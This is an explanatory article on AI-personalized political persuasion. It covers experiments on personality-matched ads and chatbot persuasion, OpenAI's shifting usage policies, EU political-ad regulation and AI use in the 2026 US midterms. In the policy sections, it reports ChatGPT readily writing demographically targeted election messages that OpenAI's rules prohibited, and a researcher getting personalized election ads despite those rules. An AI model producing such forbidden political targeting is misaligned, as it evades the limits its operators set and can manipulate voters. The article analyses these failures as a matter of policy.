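Other experiments suggest that personalization improves people's ratings of a message more readily than it changes the outcomes campaigns care about. In a preregistered study by Matz and colleagues, in which each person saw only one version of a message, matching the message to the person improved ratings of both an iPhone ad and a climate speech, but had no significant effect on how much people would pay for the phone or donate to the politician. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested a chatbot that secretly adapted to people's heart rate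 and pupil size. After participants were told about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but how far they moved toward its position did not clearly change. The study had only 24 participants, who all learned of the sensing halfway through, so the result is only a hint that ratings of persuasiveness can change without a similar change in people's opinions.

Even if the Bristol team is right about the link, the implied attitude change is small. The ChatGPT coefficient gives a gap of 0.06 rating points between a matched and a clearly mismatched ad, or about 0.05 standard deviations. If the correlation of 0.41 were entirely causal, attitudes would shift by 0.05 × 0.41 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 30, that is about 0.6 points, close to the 0.43 that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured directly. The comparison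 is loose because their baseline was an unpersonalized conversation rather than a mismatched ad, but the favorable and unfavorable results may differ less in the size of the effect than in how researchers describe it.

### Persuasive conversations without a profile

Newer models have become much more persuasive, for reasons that seem to have little to do with stored personal data. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, a conversation raised the share of people who favored in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted a minute at most, so part of the difference may come from the extra time and attention a conversation takes.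 On this issue, models told only to persuade did about as well as models also told to use information. Across both issues in the experiment, the instruction to use information made Claude slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

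The researchers attribute AI's lead to the amount of information it can deliver. In the debating study, AI wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. AI's advantage was also fairly even across the public. Of 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded, only their initial opinion and their knowledge of the issue made a significant difference to that advantage, so a campaign has little reason to choose its audience by personality or demographics.

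Carrella and colleagues cite one experiment, by Salvi and colleagues, that found a larger gain from personalization. People debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds of changing that person's opinion were 81.7 percent higher than for human debaters. Without the information, the advantage was considerably smaller. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a much smaller effect of personal data, 0.43 points, but their estimate deserves more weight because they had far more participants.

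A chatbot can also personalize its messages without any data file, by answering the objections people raise. The 0.43 points exclude this kind of personalization because the unpersonalized models in that experiment could do it too. But it cannot explain all of AI's lead over the debaters. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited AI to human message length and typing speed, it could still respond to each person, and its conversations had about as many turns. Yet it persuaded people by 4.2 points less than unrestricted AI and only tied with debaters who had practiced against it.

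## The authors' warnings about scale and regulation, and what followed

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky argue that cost and effort used to limit political manipulation, and that LLMs are removing those limits. Their warning applies even if no single ad is very persuasive. Campaigns can also learn about people's personalities without asking them. The researchers had their participants' consent, but they point out in Scientific American that political operators are unlikely to seek it and may not be legally required to. Operators could instead choose an audience whose Facebook interests are associated with a certain personality. Carrella and colleagues add that the platform may not detect this, because the advertiser selects interests and never mentions personality.

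The figure of 2,490 people in every 100,000 was meant to show how small effects add up across an electorate. Simchon and colleagues expect most of the benefit to go to those who can already reach very large populations. They grant that cheap AI is in one sense "a democratization of capability", since anyone can now write targeted content, but few people can deliver it to millions of voters. Nothing stops those few from making the content untruthful or manipulative.

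The point about cost is good, because a gain of half a percentage point may not be worth a day of a copywriter's time for every version of an ad, but may be worth it if each version costs almost nothing. The point that small effects add up is weaker, because the larger experiments found little or no advantage over a good generic message. Rival campaigns can also use the same models, so some of the effect should cancel out.

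Some of the group's objections are to secrecy and the use of personal data, so they would stand even if matching ads to personality persuaded nobody. Carrella and colleagues note that a party can promise different things to different voters, and its opponents can't challenge the promises because only the sender and recipient see them. Campaigns can also use targeting to discourage people from voting, as the Trump campaign allegedly did in 2016 with ads reminding African Americans of Hillary Clinton's past remarks.

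### From regulation to warnings

In Scientific American, the authors considered a rule requiring AI output to be unbiased and fair whatever the user asks for, but they doubted it would work. They argued that people can evade such a rule by modifying open models, whose files anyone may download, and that it may be impossible to determine what "unbiased" means. They added that online regulation has become so partisan in the United States that a court had temporarily barred the government from communicating with social media platforms about election misinformation.

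All three doubts are reasonable, but they apply mainly to rules about what a model may write. Such rules probably wouldn't catch the Bristol ads, because neither version of the vaccine ad is obviously biased or unfair. The problem the authors describe arises when a campaign chooses who sees which version, and a government can regulate that choice without judging the text.

The authors' own proposal was software that would compare a user's personality with an ad's openness score, using the team's 2023 text model, and display a warning if the match looked "too good to be true". Earlier research gave some support for this idea. It had found that ads lose much of their effect when people learn that the advertiser used data in ways they consider unacceptable, and that people detect targeted ads better after learning about their own personality.

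However, a close match between an ad and a user's personality is weak evidence of targeting. Suppose that ads' openness scores follow a bell curve and that the software gives a warning whenever an ad is within half a standard deviation of the user. A person of average openness would then get a warning for about 38 percent of all ads, even if nobody had targeted any of them. A warning about a single ad will therefore often be a false alarm, and the software would do better to look for a long run of close matches.

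### Testing the warning

Carrella and colleagues tested the idea in three studies with 666, 432 and 669 people. They recruited only people in the top or bottom 30 percent for openness, so that it was clear which ads suited them. Everyone rated ten ads that matched their personality and five that did not. Five of the matching ads, chosen at random for each person, appeared behind a popup that participants had to close. In the later studies, participants read in the popup that the ad seemed to use "a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably psychological microtargeting.

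The researchers changed the procedure after study 1. They told participants that a browser extension had compared the ad's text with their answers to an earlier personality test, and they checked that people understood the instructions. They also dropped government recommendations such as COVID-19 advice, because a warning might have made sound medical advice look manipulative. Real warning software would face the same problem. Study 2b repeated study 2a with people who had never taken part in the group's microtargeting research. (These studies are separate from the 2a and 2b of the 2024 paper.)

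| Study | Participants | Advantage of matching ads, in rating points (95% confidence interval) | Change caused by the warning (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 (0.061 to 0.369) | −0.026 (−0.097 to 0.044) |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 (0.011 to 0.287) | −0.033 (−0.106 to 0.039) |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 (0.014 to 0.328) | −0.063 (−0.126 to −0.001) |

People rated ads that matched their personality higher in all three studies, and the advantage is about as large as one would expect from the 2024 results for human-written ads. The intervals are wide, partly because of the random slopes, and in two of the three studies they come close to zero.

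These studies didn't retest the ChatGPT result, because they used only human-written ads from the team's Facebook collection. As in the first two studies of the 2024 paper, the matching and mismatched ads were different ads, so they may also have differed in subject. Within each group of ads, how closely an ad matched a person didn't consistently predict its rating, but the researchers had chosen people and ads from the extremes, which left little variation to detect.

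The warning lowered ratings slightly each time, but the drop was statistically significant only in study 2b, and barely so (p = 0.046). The researchers then ran equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore. They treated anything within 0.126 points of zero, a tenth of a standard deviation, as negligible. All three results passed, and the researchers concluded that the warnings had no practically meaningful effect.

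That threshold makes the conclusion easy to reach. Matching ads had an advantage of only 0.149 to 0.215 points, so a warning could have removed more than half of it and still have counted as negligible. A rough pooling of the three studies, which is not in the paper, suggests the warning's effect was about 0.04 points, or a quarter of the advantage. The studies clearly support the claim in the paper's title that the warning didn't eliminate the advantage, but they don't rule out a small effect.

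Carrella and colleagues offer several explanations. Participants knew that their personality scores came from surveys they had willingly completed, which may have made the targeting seem harmless. The case for warnings had rested on people's dislike of covert data collection, which the experiment did not involve. People also tend to accept personalized content more readily than the data collection behind it. Some participants may have taken the popup as confirmation that the ad suited them. Warnings may also be weak in general, since false information continues to influence people after they have accepted a correction.

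The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on transparency, and the group writes that the warnings' lack of effect "raises potential concerns" about this approach. They add that warnings might still reduce clicking and sharing, which they did not measure, or make the public more willing to support regulation. They suggest combining warnings with training that helps people recognize targeted ads.

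### What OpenAI's rules allowed

Simchon and colleagues write that rephrasing text for microtargeting "does not violate OpenAI's usage policies", and that there are "accordingly no built-in safeguards" against it. The first claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), which were updated on February 15 of that year and prohibited "Political campaigning or lobbying" without qualification. The team generated its ChatGPT ads that month.

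OpenAI narrowed the ban in March 2023. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, the new rules banned producing campaign materials in high volumes, aiming them at specific demographics and building campaign chatbots. The Washington Post's *AI could be used in the 2024 election from disinformation to ads* (2023) illustrates OpenAI's distinction with a candidate who could use ChatGPT to revise a stump speech but not to write 100,000 different messages for 100,000 voters.

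OpenAI revised its policies again on January 10, 2024, 19 days before the Bristol paper appeared. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), the rule that month forbade political campaigning, "including generating campaign materials personalized to or targeted at specific demographics".

The authors' reading has some merit. Their ads were about issues rather than candidates, and openness is a personality trait, not a demographic group. They showed the ads to paid research participants, so they weren't campaigning. An OpenAI employee, Kim Malfacini, also told the Post that the company did not want to block legitimate material such as "campaign materials for disease prevention", which could include some versions of the vaccine ad.

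But the authors' statement went beyond research and public health. They wrote that "political campaign managers" and interest groups also had access to the technology at the time. A campaign manager who mass-produced personalized election ads would have broken both the March 2023 and January 2024 rules. The original vaccine ad, which urged people to put pressure on the prime minister, could also count as lobbying.

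The authors were right that little stood in the way of using AI to microtarget political ads. OpenAI's rules prohibited it, but the safeguards to prevent it were missing. In August 2023 the Post found that ChatGPT would readily write a message urging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump, two months after OpenAI had told the newspaper that such messages broke its rules. On January 15, 2024, a Mozilla researcher produced personalized election ads in about five minutes with an ordinary subscription.

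In the known cases where OpenAI acted during this period, it did so after they had attracted publicity. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reports that OpenAI objected after FiscalNote, a firm that serves lobbyists, advertised its use of ChatGPT in a press release. In January 2024 OpenAI banned Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* reports that the ban was a response to a Post story.

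### The rules in 2026

OpenAI now prohibits uses of its tools that fairly closely resemble the "manipulation machine". Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids using them to create individualized or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews the messages first, or to decide which voter should receive which message. Its *Usage policies* (2026) also prohibits classifying individuals by their personal traits, including by profiling. Together these rules cover writing different versions of a message, inferring people's personalities and matching versions to people. Campaigns may still use the tools for internal work and to draft remarks that a person will deliver.

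OpenAI's definition of political campaigning, however, may not cover every political ad. It covers scaled messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. An ad about access to vaccines supports none of these, so it might fall outside the definition, although the ban on lobbying could still apply. It may also be hard to tell a request's purpose from its wording. The Bristol researchers asked ChatGPT to make an ad appeal to people high or low in openness, a request that a shoe company might also make.

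The fullest evidence on enforcement comes from a Washington Post investigation that Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes at length. In late July and early August, Post reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers for a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. They repeated the request around the start of September, and ChatGPT refused on the grounds that it could not target a demographic group. It was less consistent about fundraising emails for a named candidate, writing them and later refusing to on the same day.

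This suggests that enforcement had improved since 2023 but remained unreliable. The Post's example concerned a demographic group, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT would refuse to tailor a political ad to a personality trait. *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reports that OpenAI set up the war room in October to watch for misuse and for rogue behavior by models.

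Even perfect enforcement of OpenAI's rules would cover only its own products. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist affiliated with Harvard, told the Post in 2023 that language models were "no longer governed by any one company's policies". The Bristol group has the same concern about open models, and it applies equally to company and government rules.

### The European Union regulates targeting

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, most of which took effect on October 10, 2025, restricts the use of personal data to decide who sees a political ad online. It doesn't require AI output to be unbiased, the approach the authors had doubted. Advertisers may target people only with data collected from them directly, and only if they have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The regulation also bans profiling based on especially sensitive data, such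 as political opinions, religion, ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation.

Personality is not on the list of sensitive data, so the law doesn't ban targeting by openness outright. But it rules out the scenario in Scientific American, in which a campaign quietly infers people's personalities from their likes and sends them political ads to match. It is harder to say how the law applies if someone consents to the use of their likes without realizing that a campaign can turn them into a personality score. And since openness predicts political attitudes, a regulator might treat an openness score as a stand-in for political opinions, which would bring it under the ban.

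The regulation also requires a label telling people when an advertiser has targeted a political ad. The Bristol popup was a more intrusive version of this label, so Carrella and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that the label will make targeted ads much less persuasive. But labels may still help journalists and opponents find out what a party is telling different voters, together with the public archive of online political ads that the regulation provides for.

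Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the rules took effect. Meta announced the same in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. Its decision also covered ads on social issues, which include the Bristol team's vaccine ad. The Bristol studies imitated paid ads on Facebook, where Meta's withdrawal goes much further than a ban on personality targeting. Neither company's decision affects the UK, where the team did its research, or the United States.

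### AI messages in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI widely in 2026, though it is hard to tell how much of this involved tailored messages. The Post found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. Subscribing does not in itself break OpenAI's rules, but two of the candidates said they had used their subscriptions for advertising, which OpenAI prohibits. Another disclosed using AI to draft and personalize political messages or to create synthetic media, but did not name the software. About 30 political action committees and parties had also paid OpenAI. The Republican National Committee had spent the most, at only about $9,700.

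Consultants told the Post that campaigns use AI more than these disclosures show, and keep quiet about it because voters distrust messages they know to be AI-written. In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 57 percent of respondents said they used AI at work every day, up from 34 percent a year earlier, but mainly for internal tasks.

After the election, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* on AI-made ads in a campaign where deepfakes, or fabricated likenesses of real people, had been common. Deepfakes are a different use of the technology from tailored messages, so we can't infer from an unconvincing fake video of a candidate whether a text message written for a particular voter works.

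AI text conversations were the newest form of tailored messaging. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that campaigns supply with approved material and instructions for engaging voters. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what people care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used the technology despite being "personally pretty against AI" because he wanted voters to feel listened to.

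These chatbots adapt to what a voter writes, not to a personality score as in the Bristol studies. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that campaigns use the data they collect about each voter to shape later messages. Some people in the political texting business expect the chatbots to be revolutionary, while others think political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.
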